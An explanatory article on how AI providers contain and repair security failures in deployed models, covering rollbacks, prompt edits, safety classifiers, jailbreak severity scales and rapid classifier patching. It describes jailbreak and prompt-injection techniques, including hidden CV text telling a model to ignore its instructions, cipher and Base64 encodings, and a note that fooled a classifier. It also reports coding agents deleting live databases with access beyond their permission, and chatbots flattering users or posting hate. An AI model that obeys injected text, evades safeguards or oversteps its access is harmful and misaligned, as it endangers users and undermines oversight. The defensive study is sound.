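# Emergency response and targeted fine-tuning for security problems in released AI models

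## What a provider can change after release

Emergency response for a released AI model means limiting harm once the model turns out to have a security problem. The provider, the organisation that runs the model as a service, can restrict or withdraw the model within hours. It can also repair the model through targeted fine-tuning, which is further training on data built around the failure. Fine-tuning takes longer because it needs data, computing time and tests, so the first measure in an emergency often limits harm without repairing the model.

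Two emergencies are publicly documented in detail. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April and describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In June 2026 Anthropic suspended all access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. The US government had placed export controls on both after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter around it.

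OpenAI went back to an older model, and Anthropic added a component. Both had a choice because the model is only one of several parts of an AI service.

### The parts of a deployed service

The model itself is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Every answer depends on the same weights, so changing them can affect any answer. It is also the slowest change to make. According to the *RLHF Book*, a textbook on training language models from human feedback, one stage of the original training of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model released in November 2025, took four weeks on 200 graphics processors. A repair can be much smaller, since a few thousand examples are enough to change a model's behaviour substantially, but somebody still has to write or collect the examples and test the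 result.

Editing the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before every conversation, is far quicker. By Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI knew that the new GPT-4o was misbehaving, and staff changed the system prompt late that night, before they started the rollback (the return to the earlier version). OpenAI said the edit quickly reduced much of the harm. But a system prompt only adds to the text from which the model predicts its answer, so the edit did not change the weights or remove any tendency to flatter that the update had put there.

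Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check requests or outputs and can block them. Providers can depend heavily on them. Anthropic's two suspended models share one underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had a new classifier ready by 30 June, 18 days after the suspension. A classifier doesn't change the main model's answers unless it blocks something, but it can block harmless content. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead.

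Many services also connect the model to tools, making it an agent that can search files, run code or use login keys on a user's behalf. Permissions determine what an agent may do with its tools, and they are set in ordinary software outside the model. Engineers can change them without any training, and the effect is easy to predict, because an agent without a key to a database cannot delete it, whatever text the model produces. After a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, Replit's chief executive announced fixes that were all outside the model: automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better recovery systems and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025).

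A provider can also cut off an abusive user without affecting others, as long as it can identify whom to block. Anthropic could not block only the users covered by the government's order, which barred foreign nationals from the two models, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to the company statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, while its other models stayed available.

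Finally, a provider can restore an earlier version of the model if it has kept one in working order. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep ChatGPT stable while it moved traffic to the earlier version. A rollback removes the whole update, so OpenAI also lost intended improvements in memory and in the freshness of the model's data.

All this assumes that the model runs on the provider's own machines. If a copy is on a user's phone or laptop, the provider has to send out a patch (a change meant to remove one identified failure), and the device has to go online to download it.

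### Kinds of problem found in service

The Amazon report on Fable 5 described a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The researchers worded their requests so that the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could do the same, so by its account the safeguard had failed but an attacker would have gained very little.

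In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, as in a jailbreak, because the attack comes from instructions hidden in material that the model reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter has a model score job applications, and one applicant has put invisible text in a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model does so.

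OpenAI itself introduced the harmful behaviour in GPT-4o, without any attacker, in an update meant to improve the model. The behaviour reached people who had asked for nothing unusual. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the matter.

An agent can also go beyond what its user has permitted. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, deleted the firm's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It then used an access token (a digital key) that was meant for a limited function but gave much wider access, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production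 environment after acting autonomously*. The agent was Cursor, running a model from Anthropic, and the cloud company Railway hosted the database. Retraining the model might have made the deletion less likely. A narrower token or a confirmation step at Railway would have prevented it, but the model provider controlled neither.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because they would not contain the phrase.

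### Why repairing a model differs from repairing software

David C's comparison with SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack on websites, shows the difference. A badly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a command can get the database to run it. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text to the database separately, marked as data, so that the database can never treat it as a command. A programmer can replace the faulty line, read the new one and see why the attack no longer works.

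A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. For example, a recruiter's instructions and an applicant's CV reach it as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token. Providers can make prompt injection harder by training the model to give priority to the real instructions, or by marking the CV as data. David C doubts that anything will remove prompt injection in the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection. He therefore recommends fixed limits on what the surrounding system can do, so that a successful injection achieves little.

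Model behaviour is also statistical. The same request can produce different answers, and a slight rewording can matter, so a provider can only measure how often a failure occurs. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That rate may be good enough for accidental failures, but it offers less protection against somebody who keeps trying. If a patch stops 99 attempts in 100, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can close the account long before the hundredth, but properly removing a software flaw stops every attempt to exploit it.

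The third difficulty is side effects. Changing a line of code can also break unrelated functions, but programmers can usually trace which parts of a program depend on that line. Nobody can trace the effects of changing a model's weights as reliably. The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model flatter users. Training a model to refuse one dangerous request carries the same kind of risk. For example, the model may begin to refuse harmless requests that resemble the dangerous one.

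Classifiers are also models, so they share some of these weaknesses. Only the ordinary software around a model, including permissions and accounts, can be repaired in the traditional sense.

### Three ways of training a model further

Training can change a model's behaviour a great deal without teaching it new facts. The *RLHF Book* illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model trained only to predict text from the internet and other sources gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with loosely related text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. A model with further training gives the name and his dates in office, then stops. Providers use the same methods to make repairs, and the example of the recruiter's tampered CV can show how each would work.

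In supervised fine-tuning, trainers give the model example requests with the answers they want, and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely, token by token. This is usually called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with answers. Here, an example would pair a CV containing hidden text with a fair score for the candidate. The method is comparatively inexpensive, but the examples only show the model what to produce, not what to avoid.

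Preference tuning adds that missing half. The trainers supply two answers to the same request, one better than the other, and the training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. For the CV, the better answer scores the candidate on merit and the worse one obeys the hidden text. (The *RLHF Book* uses the term more widely, to include reinforcement learning from human preferences.)

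Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers to requests. A scoring method rates the answers, and the training makes highly rated ones more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The score may come from people, from a model trained to imitate their judgements, or from an automatic check. In the recruiter's case, the model would assess many tampered CVs and earn a high score whenever the hidden text left its assessment unchanged. The *RLHF Book* says that reinforcement learning from human feedback carries over to new situations much better than instruction tuning does, but costs more. The score only approximates what the provider wants, so a model can become very good at earning it while getting worse at the task. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training probably had some of this effect, since users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them.

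### The Chinese clause and the order of work

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025 and covers both emergency measures and repair by training in a single clause. In English translation, section 5.3 b calls for regular monitoring and "model emergency management measures". Providers must deal promptly with problems they find in service and improve the model "through targeted fine-tuning of instructions, reinforcement learning, and other methods". "Fine-tuning of instructions" translates 指令微调, the usual Chinese term for instruction tuning, in which the provider tunes the model rather than the instructions.

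The standard also uses the word 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "safety" and "security". The drafters gave the Chinese original the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), but the translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, mostly chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals more with accidents than with deliberate abuse. The standard is broad under either translation. Its appendix lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets, and the standard would cover a flattering chatbot that harms its users' mental health as well as a jailbreak.

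Section 5.3 b sets no deadline and does not specify the emergency measures. Other sections require providers to keep backups of their models and to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. TC260, the committee behind the standard, published separate *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in September 2025.

A full response follows roughly this order. The provider prepares before anything goes wrong and grades a problem's severity when a report arrives. It then contains the harm by restricting the service or, if that isn't enough, by rolling back or suspending the model. Engineers look for the cause, build training data to correct it, and train the model on that data using supervised and preference tuning or reinforcement learning. They test the patch before normal service returns, and the provider reports to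 the authorities and users. Real emergencies are less orderly. For example, OpenAI ended the immediate problem with GPT-4o without new training, and the repair Anthropic announced for Fable 5 was a new classifier.

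## Preparing for an emergency and grading a report

A provider can turn off a single feature only if engineers gave it its own switch, so decisions made before release limit the options in an emergency. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a US government guide to computer security incidents for AI developers and divides the work into four stages.

In the preparation stage, the provider works out what could go wrong, writes a response plan and decides who may act on it. During monitoring and analysis, staff watch how the model behaves and how people use it, and sort real incidents from false alarms. Execution begins once they have confirmed a serious problem. They judge its severity, contain the harm, start on a repair and warn the customers and officials who need to know. In recovery, they test the repaired model, restore service and ask why earlier checks missed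 the problem. They use the answers in the next round of preparation.

O'Brien and colleagues focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, but most of the preparations would be just as useful for dealing with a chatbot that flatters users. They support their framework with practices from other industries and hypothetical scenarios, not with trials at AI companies. The framework assumes that the developer controls access to the model, so it does not cover models whose weights anyone can download.

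### What has to exist before release

Someone needs the authority to withdraw the model at any hour. In one of the invented scenarios, a model's answers start to go wrong between one and two in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By five, the security team has concluded that somebody is hacking the service, but the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team's leader consults the written plan, which gives the leader permission to act without waiting for either of them, and shuts the model down.

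A company can also share this authority. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can stop it by pulling a cord. Sharing authority speeds up necessary stops but makes mistaken ones more likely, and O'Brien and colleagues let each company decide how to balance the two. They recommend automatic action where a person would be too slow. For example, a filter should block a pathogen design without waiting for approval, because nobody can take the design back once a user has it. They also suggest graded thresholds, so that weak evidence is enough to filter some outputs but a shutdown requires much stronger evidence.

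To roll back a model, the provider needs the old weights, the system prompt, classifiers and software that ran with them, and enough computing capacity to carry full traffic. GB/T 45654-2025 requires backups, but they may not work if nobody has tried to run them. Engineers should practise the switch and know how the old version performs on current safety tests, because it may have the same fault as the new one.

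Separate switches for web browsing, memory, file access and other features let engineers disable one and leave the rest running. Engineers need to test beforehand what happens to customers' software when a feature is turned off.

Investigators depend on logs, especially when a report arrives weeks after the event. A useful log records the model version, the system prompt, the classifiers' decisions and, for an agent, every action it took with its tools. Attackers may spread their work over so long a period that no single event sets off an alarm, and logs kept only briefly can miss them. Keeping logs longer, however, means storing more of users' private conversations and adding to a volume of data that can already overwhelm a security team.

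Customers who have built products on the model need warning that it may become unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on a fallback with them in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and to write the right to restrict the model into the contract. The contract should also exempt such restrictions from any guarantee of continuous service, which would otherwise put the provider under pressure to restore a dangerous model. The provider should contact safety-critical customers first, so it needs to know in advance who they are. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few other products depended on either, and withdrawing a model that thousands of companies use is much harder.

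Finally, staff need to rehearse the plan, including for failures nobody has anticipated, when they will have only general rules on severity, temporary measures and whom to call. There is little public evidence of how much rehearsal helps. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said preparation reduced red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot, but he was describing his own company's work.

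Developers' public commitments cover some of this list. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return in June 2026, it said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. The announcement does not say who has authority to withdraw a model or how quickly Anthropic would respond to less severe jailbreaks. There is better evidence of readiness from OpenAI, which has shown that it can roll back a model in about a day.

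### Receiving reports from outside

Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5, and outsiders will find many others. Whether they tell the provider depends partly on whether it has given them a way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, surveyed the leading developers' reporting channels and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both authors have an interest in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

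Both companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted first, then sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to publish anything without consent. The company grades their findings against criteria they can't see. In July 2026 Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on the platform HackerOne. Anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

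Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, but found no way to describe a jailbreak method and received no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

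Some secrecy is justified because an attacker could use a published jailbreak before the provider has blocked it. But the weapons agreements also cover jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and they don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Software security has long used an embargo of a few months, during which the finder may still tell affected parties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for AI, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and notify every affected developer at once. Researchers from several US universities took a step towards this in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, the centre that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988.

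The clearinghouse would also remove a conflict of interest. A developer that grades reports on its own model has reason to understate their severity, because a serious jailbreak damages its reputation and a written record of one may help somebody sue. Developers may not act on this incentive, but outsiders cannot check when the grading criteria are hidden.

### Checking a report

A report is unconfirmed until the provider has tested it. Some alarms are false, and others come from the company's own testers. Staff who get too many of either learn to ignore alarms, so it helps to sort them quickly.

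Investigators should preserve the evidence before they change anything. They need the exact prompts, the whole conversation, the time, the product and the model version, since a later update may make the failure impossible to repeat. If an attack is still going on, blocking the account limits the harm, but watching it for a while can show who the attacker is and what they want.

They then try to reproduce the failure on the same version with all its safeguards running, and count how often it happens. A few attempts aren't enough. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, all 20 of 20 attempts will fail 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20), and the team may wrongly dismiss the report. With 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is below one in 30,000. They should also vary the wording, because a technique that still works after rewording will be harder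 to block.

The next test is whether weaker or older models, or ordinary software tools, can do the same. After the Amazon report, Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, and all eight could. Such a result gives the provider more time to respond.

Last, the provider has to find every exposed product. Fable 5 was available through Anthropic's chat service, its developer platform, two other Anthropic applications, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Each product may have its own system prompt, tools and filters, so a jailbreak that fails in one can work in another. A provider that already keeps a record of who has access to the model and how can find the exposed products in hours.

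### The four-criterion proposal

Even with these results, a provider still has to decide how urgent the problem is. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic then outlined a common scale on 30 June 2026, with drafting partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and followed it with a fuller draft in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

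The draft adds up scores on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, since the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
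- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

If capability gain is 0, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the total gives a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the provider cannot quickly block the technique, or if the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another known weakness or has already produced something very harmful, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

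Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that produces the same result today scores 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

This moving baseline is the most contestable part of the proposal. It makes sense for deciding what to repair first, since blocking one route to freely available help prevents little harm. But one company's weak safeguards can also lower the score of a jailbreak at another. FAR.AI reported in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that finding a universal jailbreak by combining publicly documented techniques cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini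 3.1 Pro. If assessors count what those models will do once jailbroken as "already available", every other provider's jailbreaks look less serious. If each company reasons this way, none has much reason to be the first to strengthen its safeguards.

Another scoring system, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, comes from a bug bounty programme for AI models and gives a score out of ten. It gives 25% of the weight to the share of companies affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to the share of subjects on which the technique works and 30% to the fidelity of the output. A technique that works on three of five companies' models, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. The formula doesn't account for what an attacker could do without the jailbreak, so it measures the weakness of safeguards across the industry rather than the danger of a particular jailbreak.

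Anthropic's July draft has no final version yet. The closest thing to one is version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, published later by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic and all three drafting partners. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework's criteria are nearly the same as Anthropic's, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

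The Forum scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and defines some of the scores more concretely. To get a 3 for scope, for instance, a jailbreak must work without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Capability gain also sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating, so a nearly useless jailbreak cannot get the top rating even if it is famous and easy to use. A 0 means that the provider should still handle the report, but under its ordinary policies and security ratings.

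### Two invented jailbreaks

Suppose the provider of a coding model receives two reports. The first describes a role-play that gets the model to write an attack on one known flaw in an outdated web forum program. The role-play takes a dozen messages, usually fails, and would save a competent attacker perhaps a day. The second describes a page of text that, when pasted before almost any request, gets the model to find new vulnerabilities, write attacks on them and produce malware, all well enough to speed up experts. The person who reported it spent months developing it and has told nobody else.

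The scale, the response times and the scores below are illustrative. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 4. A total of 1 to 4 is low and allows 30 days for a response, 5 to 8 is medium and allows a week, 9 to 12 is high and allows 24 hours, and 13 to 16 is critical and requires immediate action.

| Criterion | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak, confidential | Universal jailbreak, posted online |
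|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| Level | Low | High | Critical |
| Time to containment | 30 days | 24 hours | Immediate |

The provider can leave the narrow jailbreak for its next scheduled classifier update. It has a day to put some containment in place for the universal one, because somebody else may find the same technique, but the full repair can take longer. If the jailbreak text then appears on a public forum, the provider must respond immediately, even though the model hasn't changed. The team should therefore decide in advance how it would respond to publication and prepare that response during the first day.

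Simply adding the scores can overrate a jailbreak. One that helps an attacker only slightly, scoring 1, but gets 4 on everything else would total 13 and count as critical. The Forum's upper limit prevents this, but a provider that uses plain addition would have to shut things down over a technique that barely helps attackers.

A severity level also doesn't set a deadline by itself. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from three systems that software security teams already use. CVSS scores how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps a team decide what to do, such as act at once or wait. The jailbreak proposals combine severity with likelihood but leave most of the decision to the provider.

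### Problems that no attacker caused

All four criteria assume an attacker with a technique, but there was none to score when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. An assessor who used the scale anyway would find no gain in attacking capability and stop at CJS-0, although the model was reaching hundreds of millions of people. The coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's database would also score CJS-0.

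The draft also covers only cyberattacks, so it does not grade a jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon. It is a poor fit for prompt injection too. Hidden text that makes an agent send out a user's private files harms the user even if it gives the attacker no new skill.

In China's emergency guidelines of September 2025, TC260 sorts incidents into ten categories and grades their severity. Anthropic and its partners instead grade techniques, whether or not anyone has used them. A universal jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence can score high on their four criteria, even though it has harmed nobody and there may be no incident to grade. A faulty update can be a serious incident without involving a jailbreak.

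A provider therefore needs a second scale for grading harm that has already begun, based on how many people it affects, how badly, whether anyone can undo it and whether it is still going on. On this scale, GPT-4o needed a fast response, mainly because the harm continued with every conversation. At PocketOS, the agent had finished in nine seconds, so a fast response could protect only other customers.

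## Restricting the service while the model stays available

Once staff have graded a problem, they look for the smallest restriction that will contain it. The table lists six kinds of restriction that leave the main model's weights unchanged, ordered from least to most restrictive for users. The speeds are rough because few providers publish theirs.

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Cost to harmless users | Typical failure |
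|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking accounts | Minutes | The users identified | None, if the provider has the right people | The attacker opens another account |
| Editing the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Every conversation in that product | Usually small, but hard to predict | The model follows the new instruction only some of the time |
| Adding or tightening a classifier | A day to several weeks | Every request that resembles the problem | Blocked requests | A new technique looks unlike the training examples |
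| Sending blocked requests to a weaker model | Immediate, if the route exists | The same requests | A weaker answer instead of none | The weaker model can do the same harm |
| Removing a tool or feature | Minutes, if it has its own switch | Everyone who uses it | Loss of every legitimate use | Another product still offers it |
| Limiting access to verified users | Weeks, unless checks already exist | Everyone the provider has not verified | Loss of the model or of a whole subject | A verified user misuses it |

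### Blocking accounts

Blocking users works best when the attackers are few and identifiable and their technique has not spread, especially if the harm takes many sessions and the provider can interrupt it. But a blocked attacker can open another account, and once a technique is public, the provider would have to find everyone who uses it. Blocking doesn't help when the model misbehaves for everybody, as GPT-4o did.

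### Editing the system prompt

An edit to the system prompt reaches every user at once, so it can cause an emergency as well as end one. xAI (now SpaceXAI) did both in July 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, a software update restored a set of outdated instructions, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok began to post antisemitic replies, praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". Staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and the update had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled the chatbot.

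Engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones made the difference, and traced the behaviour to three lines. These instructed Grok to speak bluntly and not be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech. None of the lines was an instruction to express hatred, so a person reading them before release could easily have missed the danger. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

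Those lines may not be the whole explanation. PolitiFact reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had also changed Grok's public system prompt, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. This was the second such emergency in two months. On 14 May, somebody had made what xAI called an unauthorised change to the prompt, after which Grok made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A provider therefore needs to control who can edit the prompt as strictly as who can release a model.

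A week after the July emergency, xAI used the prompt to repair two faults in Grok 4, its newest model. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation of both. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet, and the results included jokes about "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Elon Musk, the company's owner, had said. The main addition to the prompt was an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok.

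Prompt edits are quick and easy to make, but their effects are uneven. The New York Times asked Grok a set of political questions as xAI changed its prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A provider that adds a safety instruction can expect similarly uneven results, and attackers will look for the topics where the instruction has the least effect.

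### Why classifiers block so many harmless requests

A classifier can stop a technique no matter who uses it. It also makes mistakes, and these fall mostly on harmless users because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them harmful. Its classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

- Harmful requests blocked: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
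- Harmless requests blocked: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one blocked request in a hundred is harmful, and raising detection to 100% would hardly change that. For half of blocked requests to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 0.1% to about 0.001%.

An average of one false alarm per thousand harmless requests can hide a much higher rate for some users, because false alarms cluster. If all 1,000 daily false alarms fall among 20,000 requests from programmers debugging security code, the classifier will block one in 20 of those requests. Blocking accounts automatically is also risky. A provider that did so after a single flag could lock out up to 1,000 harmless customers a day to catch ten harmful requests. Waiting for several flags only partly solves this, because a customer whose ordinary work sets off the classifier once will probably set it off again.

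### Patching a classifier from one example

When a new jailbreak appears, the provider may have only one example to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark to measure how much protection training on so little can give. They argued that nobody had made a model that resists every jailbreak, and that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. They suggested that providers should also get good at noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

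The benchmark uses six attack strategies. In one, a second model keeps rewording a harmful request until it works. Others hide the request in an unfinished table or computer script, write it in a cipher, or lead up to it over several turns of conversation. Another fills the prompt with examples of a model obeying harmful requests, and the last asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing. Each strategy has a variant left out of the defence's training. The cipher attack, for instance, uses a Caesar cipher or numerical character codes in training and Morse code in the variant. The harmful tasks also differ between the training and test sets, so a defence can't succeed by memorising the training tasks.

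Peng and colleagues attacked three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that checks requests. They gave the defence between one and 25 successful examples of each strategy. Another model then studied each example, summarised how it worked and wrote imitations aimed at other harmful tasks, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. They call this step proliferation. All five of the defences they compared use its output:

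- Guard fine-tuning trains the classifier further on the jailbreaks, the imitations and an equal number of harmless requests.
- The regex method has a model write text patterns, and blocks any request that matches one.
- The embedding method turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its content, and trains a simple statistical classifier on those numbers.
- The few-shot method leaves the classifier's weights alone but shows it the five most similar known jailbreaks alongside each new request.
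- The defence prompt adds a reminder to the user's request, which a model has written and revised until it stops a similar jailbreak.

Guard fine-tuning did best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than fifteenfold on the unseen variants. Text patterns also cut the rate more than fifteenfold on attacks of the same kind but did much worse on the variants, as expected of a method that matches particular wording. Results on the variants better indicate how a defense would perform in an emergency, because attackers will alter a technique once it stops working.

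Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers only repeated the original examples during training, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both kinds of test. With the full set of imitations, the figure was about 1.3%. Some imitations were inaccurate, though. One was supposed to be a request for a bomb but was instead a request for a household device to warn the neighbourhood of emergencies. Enough examples like that could teach a classifier to block harmless requests.

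The patched systems refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But the test requests came from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from which filters had already removed inappropriate material, so few were likely to be borderline. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often the systems would wrongly refuse security programmers, who suffer most from false alarms. The experiment also assumes that the provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues add that fast patching suits misuse that requires prolonged access, since a patch comes too late if a single answer can cause great harm.

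The classifier itself could be manipulated. Llama Guard is also a language model, and the researchers got the attack with many examples past it by adding a note to each message claiming that the message was safe and should be rated safe.

### Later tests of fast updates

There seems to be no exact replication, but three later projects tested the same idea under other conditions.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examined how quickly a classifier goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, ordered by date. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

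Retraining the classifier on its own labels works while jailbreaks change gradually, because it still recognises most new ones. It fails on a completely new kind, which the classifier would label harmless and then learn to let through. Piet and colleagues added a second test that separates the suspected jailbreak from the user's question, attaches the jailbreak to questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This test caught some attacks that the retrained classifier missed, but its false-alarm rate was 1%, so they suggest using it to alert analysts.

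A safety classifier can perform much worse on a new kind of attack. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain wording, but 12% when they encoded the same requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. They built a much smaller classifier that picks out unfamiliar-looking requests and trains on them. The classifier reached its best protection against a new attack after a median of two training updates, though some attacks took as many as 38.

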